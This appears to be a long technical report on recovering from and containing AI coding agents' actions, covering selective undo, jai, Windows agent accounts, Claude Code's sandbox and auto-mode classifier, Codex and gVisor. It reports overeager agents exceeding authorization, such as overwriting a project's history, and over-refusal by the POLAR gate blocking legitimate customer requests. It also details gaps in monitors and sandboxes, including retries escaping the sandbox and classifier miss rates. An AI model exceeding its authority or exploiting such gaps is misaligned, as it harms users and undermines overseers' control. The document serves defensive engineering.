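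All four files gave the same result in each case. The merge is the best of the three here, but text is an easy case because a program can compare it line by line. The edits also happened one after another, so the test does not show what happens if the colleague saves the file during the recovery.

Removing one past change while keeping later ones is called selective undo. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on tracking changes to data, defines the goal of selective undo as the state that would exist if the unwanted operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is difficult when later work depends on the mistake. If a colleague has calculated a total from the agent's wrong figure, correcting the figure still leaves the total wrong.

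*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of selective undo, using agents that change their own settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, an agent made one change, a second legitimate change followed, and the system had to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 because it always removes the second change too. Saving and restoring only the values affected by the first change worked in all 300 when the second change was elsewhere, but in 159 when both changes affected the same part of the settings, such as the same list. Recovery programs written by a language model did worse, succeeding in 243 tasks when the changes were in different places and 131 when they were in the same place.

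These results favour small snapshots over large ones if people keep working after the agent.

### A deleted table that leaves a trace

Waghmare and Sufi next tested whether a tool's obvious reverse action restores the earlier state. In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and the test then deleted it. Deleting an ordinary table returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows with a feature called AUTOINCREMENT, SQLite had also created an internal table to store the last number used, and this remained, empty, after the deletion. The leftover table is probably harmless, but the restoration isn't exact, which supports the register's choice of R2.

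In a more worrying case, another user added a row to the table after the agent created it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other user's row. An automatic check that compared the database with its starting state would have passed. A recovery test therefore needs to check separately that later work has survived.

The R1 label is also too generous for some git commits. The register assigns it because a "soft reset" can move the project's history back by one version without touching the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had committed since, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on the disk. The reset also failed to restore everything after a merge of two branches, because git lost its record that a merge had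 been under way.

The R4 label for database writes can be too strict. In the test, writes took effect immediately by default, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. However, a program that had saved the old value could still reverse the change conditionally. For example, if an agent had changed a price from €10 to €12, the reverse command would set it back to €10 only if it was still €12. This restored the price when another user had changed a different row, and did nothing when another user had changed the same price.

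A tool's name isn't enough to decide whether its action is reversible. Even closing a browser tab can be undone only in some cases. In tests with unsaved text in a plain form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, which may explain some of the difference between them.

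Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and ran each with only two sets of data, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general.

Restoring an earlier state may also leave the user's problem unsolved, even when the restoration works. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after being restored.

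### POLAR's search for an inverse

A register gives each tool a class in advance. POLAR, a system for checking agents' actions, instead looks for a way to reverse an action just before the agent takes it (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). A person first lists each tool's possible inverses and what each would fail to restore. POLAR combines this list with the current state of the service to find a sequence of reverse actions, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps its full score, a compensating action loses some, and an external effect such as an email gets 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

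Suppose an agent wants to cancel a flight booking. The airline can rebook the flight, but with a new reservation number and perhaps a fee. If the person who wrote the list is 95% confident in this inverse and sets the loss at 20%, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR blocks the cancellation. With a loss of 10%, the score would be 0.855 and the cancellation would go ahead. These invented numbers show how much the decision depends on a person's estimate of the loss. POLAR doesn't test the reverse actions by running them, so it could miss problems like the trace in SQLite.

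Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but stronger models often did worse. On retail tasks, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had external effects, though a customer may have asked for them. A gate that requires a person's approval handles such requests better, because the customer can confirm them.

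The airline gains may not come from the search for inverses. In a separate test with one of the smaller models, Kang and colleagues allowed only actions with exact inverses. None were listed for the airline tasks, so POLAR blocked almost every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from changing bookings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal, and they did not measure prevented harm.

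Such a measurement is possible in a simulation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for faults in correct work, then checked whether the agents damaged it. In one task, an agent could remove a website's security certificate, and the researchers measured the harm by replaying 60 connections to the site and counting the failures. Across the tasks, a gate reduced this kind of harm by 74%. The gate relied on live signals from the benchmark, so one on an ordinary computer might be less effective. A similar test of Waghmare and Sufi's gate would also have to include people who respond to its prompts, since a gate that only prompts the user prevents nothing when the user approves the action.

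## jai, a tool that offers an overlay or a separate account

jai, the Linux sandboxing tool from Stanford, confines an agent without prompting anyone about its actions. Such prompts soon become tiresome if they appear at every risky step. A user types "jai claude" instead of "claude", and the agent starts inside a jail, which is jai's term for a sandbox with its own settings. In one mode, an overlay lets the agent appear to delete the home folder while the original files stay in place. In another, the agent runs under a separate account, and the operating system blocks it from reading the user's private files.

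According to jai's FAQ, a Stanford computer science professor wrote the program by hand after he tried to have an AI agent write a container and the result repeatedly forced him to reboot his machine. mazieres (2026) posted jai on the programmers' forum Hacker News on 28 March 2026, under the title *Go hard on agents, not on your filesystem*.

### The three modes

The modes differ in which account the agent runs under and what it finds in the home folder, as jai's *Modes* explains.

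| | Casual | Strict | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | the user's | a separate account named "jai" | the user's |
| Home folder | the user's files, seen through an overlay | an empty private folder | an empty private folder |
| Default for | jails without a name | named jails | named jails, if the "jai" account doesn't exist |

In every mode, the agent can read and change anything in the folder where the user starts jai, which is usually the project folder. It also gets its own /tmp, and the rest of the disk is read-only. jai normally refuses to start in the home folder itself, because the agent could then change everything there.

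Bare mode is a fallback for people whose home folder is on NFS, a system for keeping files on another computer. Strict mode can't give the agent access to a project stored there.

### How the overlay works

A copy-on-write overlay combines two folders into one view. In casual mode, the lower folder is the user's real home, and the jail never writes to it. The upper folder starts empty and stores the agent's changes. When the agent opens a file, Linux looks in the upper folder first, then the lower one. When the agent edits a file, Linux copies it to the upper folder and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, Linux hides the original by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper folder.

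Suppose the agent adds a line to .bashrc (one of the shell's startup files), deletes notes.txt, and creates todo.txt.

| File | Lower folder (real home) | Upper folder | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| .bashrc | original | edited copy | edited copy |
| notes.txt | original | whiteout | no file |
| todo.txt | nothing | new file | new file |

The user's own programs don't use the overlay, so they still find notes.txt and the old .bashrc. If the new line in .bashrc was a planted command, it won't run when the user opens an ordinary terminal. This protection works even if the user doesn't notice the damage, because the real home directory never changed.

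Useful changes also stay in the upper folder. To keep them, the user closes the overlay with the command "jai -u" and copies the files to the real home directory. The user needs to choose the files with some care, because copying .bashrc would also copy the planted command and overwrite any edits the user had made in the meantime.

The overlay keeps less history than YoloFS, holding only the original and the agent's latest version. If the agent creates todo.txt and later deletes it, no copy is left, because the file never existed in the lower folder. The upper folder also carries over to the next session, so an agent that has "deleted" the home folder will still find it empty the next day. Closing the overlay doesn't clear these changes, and the user has to delete them separately.

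### How the separate account works

Strict mode relies on the kernel's ordinary permission check. The "jai" account doesn't own the user's files or belong to the user's groups, so it gets only the access that the file permissions allow everybody. For example, it can't read a private key that only the owner may read.

The same check would keep the agent out of the project, because the user owns those files. jai solves this with an id-mapped mount, which makes a folder available in the jail and translates the owners' IDs. Suppose the user's ID is 1000 and the "jai" account's is 990. Inside the project folder, the kernel treats files that belong to 1000 as if they belonged to 990, so the agent can edit them. When the agent creates a file, the kernel records 1000 as the owner, so the user can edit it too. The translation applies only to folders the user has granted. NFS doesn't support it, which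 is why bare mode exists.

The account must also be dedicated. jai's installation guide rules out the existing Linux account "nobody", which id-mapped mounts use in place of owners they can't translate.

As a side effect, a file's owner no longer shows who created it. The agent's files and the user's files both belong to user ID 1000 on the disk, so anyone investigating later needs another record to tell them apart.

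### Other programs on the machine

In casual and bare modes, the agent runs under the user's ID, so it could normally shut down the user's other programs. jai prevents this with a private process namespace, which gives the jail its own list of numbered processes. Programs outside the jail aren't on the list, so the agent can't send them signals. It also can't attach to them as a debugger would, which could expose passwords in their memory.

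jai also hides the folder where many background services keep their sockets, which are connection points for other programs on the same machine. A user can make exceptions, but jai's manual warns that exposing the socket of the text editor Emacs removes the security boundary, because the agent could then have the editor run code outside the jail.

### Two commands in each mode

Suppose a user keeps a project in the home folder and starts jai there. The user also has three private keys that no other account may read: one in the usual hidden folder, .ssh, one in a home subfolder named "keys", and one in /srv, outside the home folder. The agent runs a command to delete the home folder and, in a separate test, a command to read each key. With jai's default settings, the results would be as follows.

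| Command | Casual | Strict | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the home folder | originals kept, project deleted | real home untouched, project deleted | real home untouched, project deleted |
| Read the key in .ssh | file not found | file not found | file not found |
| Read the key in "keys" | succeeds | file not found | file not found |
| Read the key in /srv | succeeds | permission denied | succeeds |

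The deletion destroys the project in all three modes because the agent has full write access to it. In strict and bare modes, the deletion also empties the jail's private home, so the user may have to reinstall the agent and log in again. jai can make the project's .git folder read-only. This protects the saved versions and stops the agent from planting a hook that would run outside the jail when the user next commits, but it also stops the agent from committing its own work.

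Any of jai's modes would have saved most of Guillemot's home directory. However, he wanted his agents to manage the real /tmp, and a jail has its own /tmp, so he might well have run that task without jai.

The overlay doesn't stop the agent from reading the keys because it intercepts only changes. In casual mode, Linux passes reads through to the original file, and the permission check succeeds because the agent has the user's ID. The key in .ssh is an exception because jai hides that folder by default.

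Bare and strict modes both give the agent an empty home, but only strict mode also changes its user ID, which protects the key in /srv. jai's comparison rates confidentiality in bare mode as weak. That seems a little harsh for someone who keeps every secret in the home folder, since the empty home hides them all. But if a mistake in the settings makes a private file outside the granted folders visible in the jail, the kernel still stops strict mode's separate "jai" account from reading it.

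### Why hiding known secrets is incomplete

In casual mode, jai hides sensitive files with masks. A mask is a whiteout that jai creates before the agent starts, so the file appears deleted to the agent. The default masks cover .ssh and .gnupg, a folder for encryption keys, among others.

The list can't cover every secret. jai's *Security Model* gives the example of .netrc, a file that may contain passwords. Masking it doesn't hide .netrc~, the backup copy that some editors create. Masks also work only inside the home folder, so they can't hide the key in /srv. A mask added after jai has created the overlay has no effect until the user closes the overlay and starts again.

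Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions. Strict mode avoids it by starting with an empty home directory, where a missing file causes an error that the user will probably notice.

jai has the same problem with credentials in environment variables. It removes variables whose names match patterns such as "\*\_TOKEN", "\*\_KEY" and "\*\_PASSWORD". A variable named DATABASE_URL matches none of these three, though database addresses often include a password. jai's documentation also shows how to reverse the rule, by removing every variable and then allowing seven that programs commonly need, such as the search path and the language setting.

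### What jai leaves open

jai doesn't restrict the network in any mode. In casual mode, an agent that finds a key can send it to anyone. Strict mode hides most keys, but the agent can still send out the project's source code and any .env file in the project folder.

Strict mode also lets the agent read files outside the home folder that every account can read. These include many system files and any private document the user has given the same permissions. In casual mode, the agent can by default connect to the user's desktop if the desktop uses Xorg, an older display system. It can then read the clipboard and send keystrokes to other windows, including those outside the jail.

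None of the modes protects the user from code that the agent leaves in the project. If the user later runs the project's tests in an ordinary terminal, the tests run with the user's full permissions.

The documentation does not claim that jai can stop a determined attacker. It recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted code, network isolation, and work where an escape would have severe consequences. This advice is in tension with jai's front page, *Run the agent. Keep your files*, which suggests using the tool for "running installer scripts you didn't write". A casual jail would have been poor protection against the malicious Nx installation script. The masks would have hidden some credentials, but the script could still have reached GitHub.

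The front page also gives the reason for accepting these limits: "If containment isn't easier than YOLO mode, nobody will bother." A container needs an image with the right tools installed, and Bubblewrap, another Linux sandbox, needs ten or more options to set up a similar view of the files.

Some evidence supports this argument. Some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports gave up on a sandbox that kept interrupting them. Most of the reported harm was overwriting or deletion, which casual mode addresses, though it does little about leaks. For an agent someone uses every day, strict mode seems better, since most of the extra work comes once, when the user installs the agent in its own jail and logs in.

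### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft has built a similar separation into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts, which are standard accounts without administrator rights. The first agent to use one was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that clicks and types in Windows programs. It works in a separate session with its own desktop, and users can share folders with it as they would with a family member with an account on the same computer.

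Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes what such an account can read. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. An agent can then request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on granted this access. Since a later preview build, described in December 2025, the user has had to consent, and can choose to always allow access, have Windows ask each time, or never allow it. The agent needs no consent for folders open to every logged-in account, such as the public user profile.

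A programmer's SSH and AWS keys are usually in hidden folders outside those six, so the agent account can't read them by default. But the six folders hold most people's letters, tax returns and photos. Consent also lets the agent write to them, and its edits change the original files. If it deletes everything in Documents, the user needs a backup to recover the files, as with the project folder in jai.

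Users can also grant more access than they expect. On Windows, the tool servers that an agent calls through MCP can run in an agent session too, where by default they can't access the user's files or credentials. But according to Microsoft's developer documentation, permission belongs to the app the user is working in. If the user grants file access because one server needs it, every server the app uses gets the same access. These servers can also connect to the internet.

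### What Windows logs

Programs that the agent starts run under the agent's account, so Windows can distinguish their actions from the user's. Microsoft (2025) says administrators can observe these actions with the account and event-log tools they already use. This improves on ordinary user permissions, under which the system records the agent's actions as the user's. Like other logs, though, these don't show whether an action came from the user's request or from planted instructions. Windows also doesn't record every file a program opens unless an administrator turns on that auditing.

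Microsoft goes further in its stated principles. It calls for agents to produce logs of their activities and says Windows "should" be able to verify them with a tamper-evident audit log, one in which any alteration would show. That wording describes a goal and doesn't establish that the log exists.

The newer version of this work is Microsoft Execution Containers, a set of sandboxes for agents. It became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. One type, the session container, gives the agent its own account. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promised "full auditability" for session containers, with each action attributed to a local account or to an identity in Entra, Microsoft's login service for organisations. In October, Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*,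 said Entra would "soon" help distinguish agents from users.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes another gap. Only process containers, a lighter type meant for quick tasks such as running generated code, can report each file or service that an agent tried to use without permission. These reports could reveal an attempted theft, but an organisation that chooses session containers for the separate account doesn't get them.

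### Results for the four test actions

The Windows column describes an agent account with its default access, before the user has shared any folders.

| Action | jai, casual mode | jai, strict mode | Windows agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files outside the project | originals in the home folder kept, deletions elsewhere refused | real home out of reach, deletions elsewhere refused | user's private files out of reach |
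| Read a credential file | succeeds unless a mask hides the file | refused if the file is private and outside granted folders | refused if the file is private |
| Send data to an unknown host | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Delete an online record with the user's credential | succeeds if the agent can read the credential | fails unless the user supplies the credential | fails unless the user supplies the credential |

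Bare mode gives the same results as strict mode, except that the agent can read and use private credential files outside the home folder.

The last row depends on the agent's job. An agent that updates a company's customer records has to log in to the service that stores them, so the user will probably put a credential in the jail or sign in on the agent's desktop. The agent can then delete a record in any of these set-ups, and discarding jai's overlay won't bring it back.

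An agent can send data out in every case in the table because file permissions and separate accounts don't limit network connections. Microsoft's Execution Containers and Claude Code's permission-based sandbox let developers restrict the destinations an agent can reach. A jai user needs another tool for that protection.

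## Claude Code's permission-based sandbox

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that limits which files and network destinations an agent's shell commands can reach. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, largely because users had stopped paying attention to approval prompts.

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. Its usage data showed that users approved 93% of requests, but most of these were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that provides better evidence. In each of 1,053 coding sessions with paid testers, the text of one approval prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.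 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own files were at risk, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts. People also seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of ordinary permission requests.

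Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed every Python or Node command, which is nearly as broad as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### One command in the sandbox

Suppose a user has turned the sandbox on and asks the agent to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, with ordinary user permissions, and starts the command inside it. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux, which the user may have to install. The command still runs under the user's account, but the operating system places extra restrictions on it. By default, it can write only to the project folder, a temporary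 folder and any folders the user has added.

The npm program starts another program to run the test files, which may start more programs, and all of them inherit the same limits. If a cleanup step in one test tries to delete the user's Documents folder by mistake, the operating system blocks the deletion, even if neither the user nor the agent has read that test.

Suppose another test downloads a file. The command can reach the network only through Claude Code's proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network traffic. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, a private view of the network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. In Manual mode, where the user approves actions, Claude Code prompts the user about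 each new host. If the user approves, the host is allowed for the rest of the session. The user can also allow it permanently.

Some legitimate programs fail under this arrangement. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't connect directly to a database running on the same machine. This protects local services that have no password but breaks any test that needs the database. The user can list the test command as an exception, but it then runs with the user's full access.

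Commands also can't change certain files inside the project, including Claude Code's settings, shell startup files and git's hooks. According to Anthropic, a command that could edit the agent's configuration could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. The agent can still write to the rest of the .git folder because it needs to commit its work, so a faulty command could delete the project's saved history, as in the report of 48,218 lost files.

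### Why the sandbox needs both limits

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limits, a command could send out anything it can read, which by default is almost the whole disk. Without the file limits, it could add a line to the shell's startup file that would later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic recommends this only for work that the user trusts not to widen its own access.

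With the default settings, the file limits mainly protect integrity, and confidentiality depends mostly on the network limits. Those are fairly coarse because the proxy normally checks the hostname but not the encrypted contents, so data can still leave through an approved destination.

### The 84% fall in prompts

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This benefits people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

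However, the figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, since a sandbox that permitted everything would also reduce prompts by 100%. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. To measure prevented harm, Anthropic would have to compare how often agents cause damage with and without the sandbox.

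### Gaps in the default settings

The sandbox is off by default, and a user turns it on with the /sandbox command or in the settings. Even then, commands can read credential files and inherit credentials stored in environment variables. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the AWS credentials file and the SSH folder as examples of readable files. Users can block particular files and variables, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block.

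Users can also mask a credential. A command then gets a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key when the command contacts a host that the user has approved for that key. A malicious script that copied the placeholder couldn't use it elsewhere. Masking requires an experimental feature that lets the proxy open encrypted traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but blocks credential files entirely, so programs that need those files to log in don't work.

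The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the sandbox's file limits don't apply to the built-in Read tool. If a user blocks the SSH folder only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open a key there, but the Read tool might. A permission rule that denies reading the folder is better, because Claude Code applies it to both shell commands and the Read tool.

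Anthropic says that local MCP servers and hooks also run directly on the user's machine, outside the sandbox. An MCP server that connects the agent to a company database could therefore read the user's files and contact any network host, whatever the sandbox settings. To restrict these processes too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar barrier.

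When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent examines the failure and can ask to run the command again with the sandbox disabled. The permission mode determines who approves the request.

| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | the user |
| Auto | a classifier |
| Bypass permissions | nobody, and the command runs |
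| Don't ask | nobody, and Claude Code refuses |

An existing rule can also approve the retry. If the user has allowed all commands that start with "curl", a data-transfer program, a curl command that fails in the sandbox can run outside it without a prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user could get a command out of the sandbox this way. Users can turn retries off with the strict sandbox mode setting.

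If the sandbox can't start because bubblewrap is missing or the system isn't supported, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. On Windows, the sandbox works only in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The developer who reported losing 48,218 files was using Windows, so the sandbox might not have been available to him. A setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, which is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should turn this setting on.

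### Codex's defaults

OpenAI's Codex starts with more restrictive settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox is on by default, and commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, which includes the project folder and temporary folders such as /tmp. Codex asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux, and a native sandbox on Windows. OpenAI doesn't list a limit on reading files among these defaults, so commands may be able to read secrets stored on the machine.

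Codex's recommended permissions also depend on how easily the user could recover. At startup, Codex recommends letting the agent write to the folder if it is under version control, and read-only access if it isn't. It also makes the .git folder read-only, which has the same drawback for commits as in jai.

Users can turn all of this off, and had done so in the most common kind of unexpected deletion that Sottiaux found. Internally, OpenAI allows Codex to run only in the read-only and workspace-write modes, and requires approval for unfamiliar network destinations. Codex can also export a log of approval decisions and tool results, but this is off by default.

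### Auto mode

Anthropic's other remedy for approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. A new user's agent therefore normally runs with a model checking its actions but without the sandbox.

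According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows reading tools and file edits inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might plant instructions.

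The classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags actions that might be dangerous, and the model then reasons about those more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

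The reported catch rate of about 83% comes from 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent went further than the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history on the server, which the user never agreed to.

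Later tests produced better results. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Both allowed the other 110. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These rates are closer to a measure of harm, but a model graded the sessions, and people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

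Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even without auto mode's safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

These are good reasons to prefer auto mode to approving prompts out of habit. However, its catch rate measures how often a model judged a sample of actions correctly, which doesn't guarantee that it will judge the next one correctly. A sandbox that denies writes to the Documents folder blocks every such write by the programs it covers, whatever the user requested and however reasonable the agent's command seems. It can still fail because of a bug, a bad setting or an approved exception.

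The difference between the sandbox and the classifier matters most when an agent keeps trying. The sandbox would block a write outside its limits every time. If an overeager agent tries three harmful actions and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but an agent could succeed before that.

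A classifier can also stop harm that a sandbox permits. If the user has allowed GitHub, the proxy treats uploads to the team's private repository and to a public repository the same way. Auto mode checks whether the destination is public before it approves the upload. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them. That rule would apply to the prompt in the credential exercise, although the classifier could still fail to enforce it.

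Using auto mode and the sandbox together therefore makes sense, and Anthropic calls auto mode a layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. But with both on, the classifier can approve new network hosts and retries outside the sandbox, so a wrong judgement can remove the enforced limit. Users who want the limit to hold even when the classifier is wrong can turn off those retries and have the proxy refuse any host that isn't on the allowlist.

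### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more. All nine are designed to defend against prompt injection, and they make a useful checklist for Claude Code's sandbox.

| Control | NVIDIA's reason | Claude Code with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Required: allow only known network destinations | an attacker could extract data or take remote control | yes for commands, with exceptions by approval |
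| Required: block writes outside the workspace | altered startup files and programs could run later outside the sandbox | yes for commands, except in folders the user adds |
| Required: block changes to the agent's configuration | hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox | yes for commands |
| Recommended: block reads outside the workspace | secrets and details of the machine help an attacker | optional |
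| Recommended: sandbox the whole tool, ideally under its own user | unsandboxed parts offer a way around the limits | needs an outer barrier |
| Recommended: use a separate kernel | a flaw in a shared kernel could expose the whole machine | no |
| Recommended: ask again for every exception | an attacker could reuse an earlier approval | a "yes" to a host normally lasts for the session |
| Recommended: supply only the secrets a task needs | a compromised agent could steal fewer of them | optional, through blocking or masking |
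| Recommended: discard or rebuild the sandbox regularly | old code and secrets accumulate | no, commands work in the user's real folders |

NVIDIA thinks some limits should hold even when a user approves an exception. It wants companies to block the most sensitive files absolutely, and says that only the user, working by hand, should change the agent's configuration.

Asking again for every exception could bring back the fatigue the sandbox was meant to relieve. NVIDIA addresses this with a narrow allowlist that covers routine work, so exceptions are rare. This will suit a stable project better than one that uses new services every day.

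The restrictions on configuration files reflect a problem that other coding agents have also had. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could cause effects outside their sandboxes because programs outside trusted files written inside.

### The four test actions with the sandbox on

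The first column of results assumes Claude Code is in Manual mode with the sandbox on and no other changes. The second assumes the same setup plus a permission rule against reading credential files, with retries turned off and only a fixed list of hosts allowed. All the results are for shell commands.

| Action | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Code, stricter settings | Codex, default settings |
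|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files outside the project | refused unless the user approves a retry | refused | refused unless the user approves, except in temporary folders |
| Read a credential file | succeeds | refused | no listed default prevents it |
| Send data to an unknown host | refused unless the user approves the host | refused | refused unless the user approves |
| Delete an online record with the user's credential | succeeds if the user has allowed the service | refused if the service or credential is off limits | refused unless the user approves network access |

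The stricter settings give good protection against the first three actions. But they don't protect the files in the project, so the user needs a copy of those files that the agent can't change.

The online record is harder to protect because the agent may have a legitimate reason to contact the service. Masking doesn't help, since the proxy would attach the real key to requests to delete the record as well as requests to read it. The agent could also delete the record through an MCP server, whose connections don't pass through the sandbox. Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool labelled destructive, but Waghmare and Sufi found that such labels often differed from their own ratings. If the agent has to use the service, the safest choice is a credential that doesn't allow deletions.

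## Containers and virtual machines in Anthropic's products

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox run on the user's kernel, although NVIDIA recommends a separate one. Two other Anthropic products provide that separation. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, under gVisor. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can work in folders the user attaches. Anthropic described both designs in May 2026. By October, Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, but existing desktop installations could still use the local virtual machine.

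### Containers, gVisor and hypervisors

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. If that kernel has a bug that a system call can trigger, code in the container may be able to take over the whole machine. gVisor's documentation describes such code as "only one system call away from host compromise".

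A filter can reduce the risk by refusing system calls that the program doesn't need. This works well for a web server that does the same few things. But an agent may install and run almost any program, so a filter loose enough for its work leaves much of the kernel exposed.

gVisor places another kernel between the code and the host. It is a new version of the Linux system calls, written in a language that prevents many memory errors, and it runs on the host as an ordinary program with few permissions. When code in the container asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and never contacts the host's kernel. When the code reads a file that the container may use, gVisor may have to make a read request of its own, but it doesn't pass on the original one. To break out, an attacker would need to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

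A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate this guest system from the host. The gVisor project calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. However, gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system safer by itself, because the code that imitates devices for the guest can also have flaws. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

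| | Ordinary container | gVisor container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the code's system calls | the host's kernel | gVisor | the guest's own kernel |
| What separates the code from the host | rules in the host's kernel | gVisor, then rules in the host's kernel | the hypervisor |
| Main cost | a kernel bug can expose the host | some Linux features don't work | reserved memory and a second kernel to start |

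### Two products with different jobs

The claude.ai container has no access to the user's disk, and its file system lasts for one session. If Claude ruins an uploaded spreadsheet, the original is still on the user's computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' data separate. The disadvantage is that Claude has no lasting workspace there and can't tidy the user's own folders.

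Cowork's users want an agent that changes their real files. Many of them are office workers who can't be expected to judge a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on users approving commands. In the first version, the virtual machine could access only two folders on the computer: the one the user had selected and Claude's settings folder.

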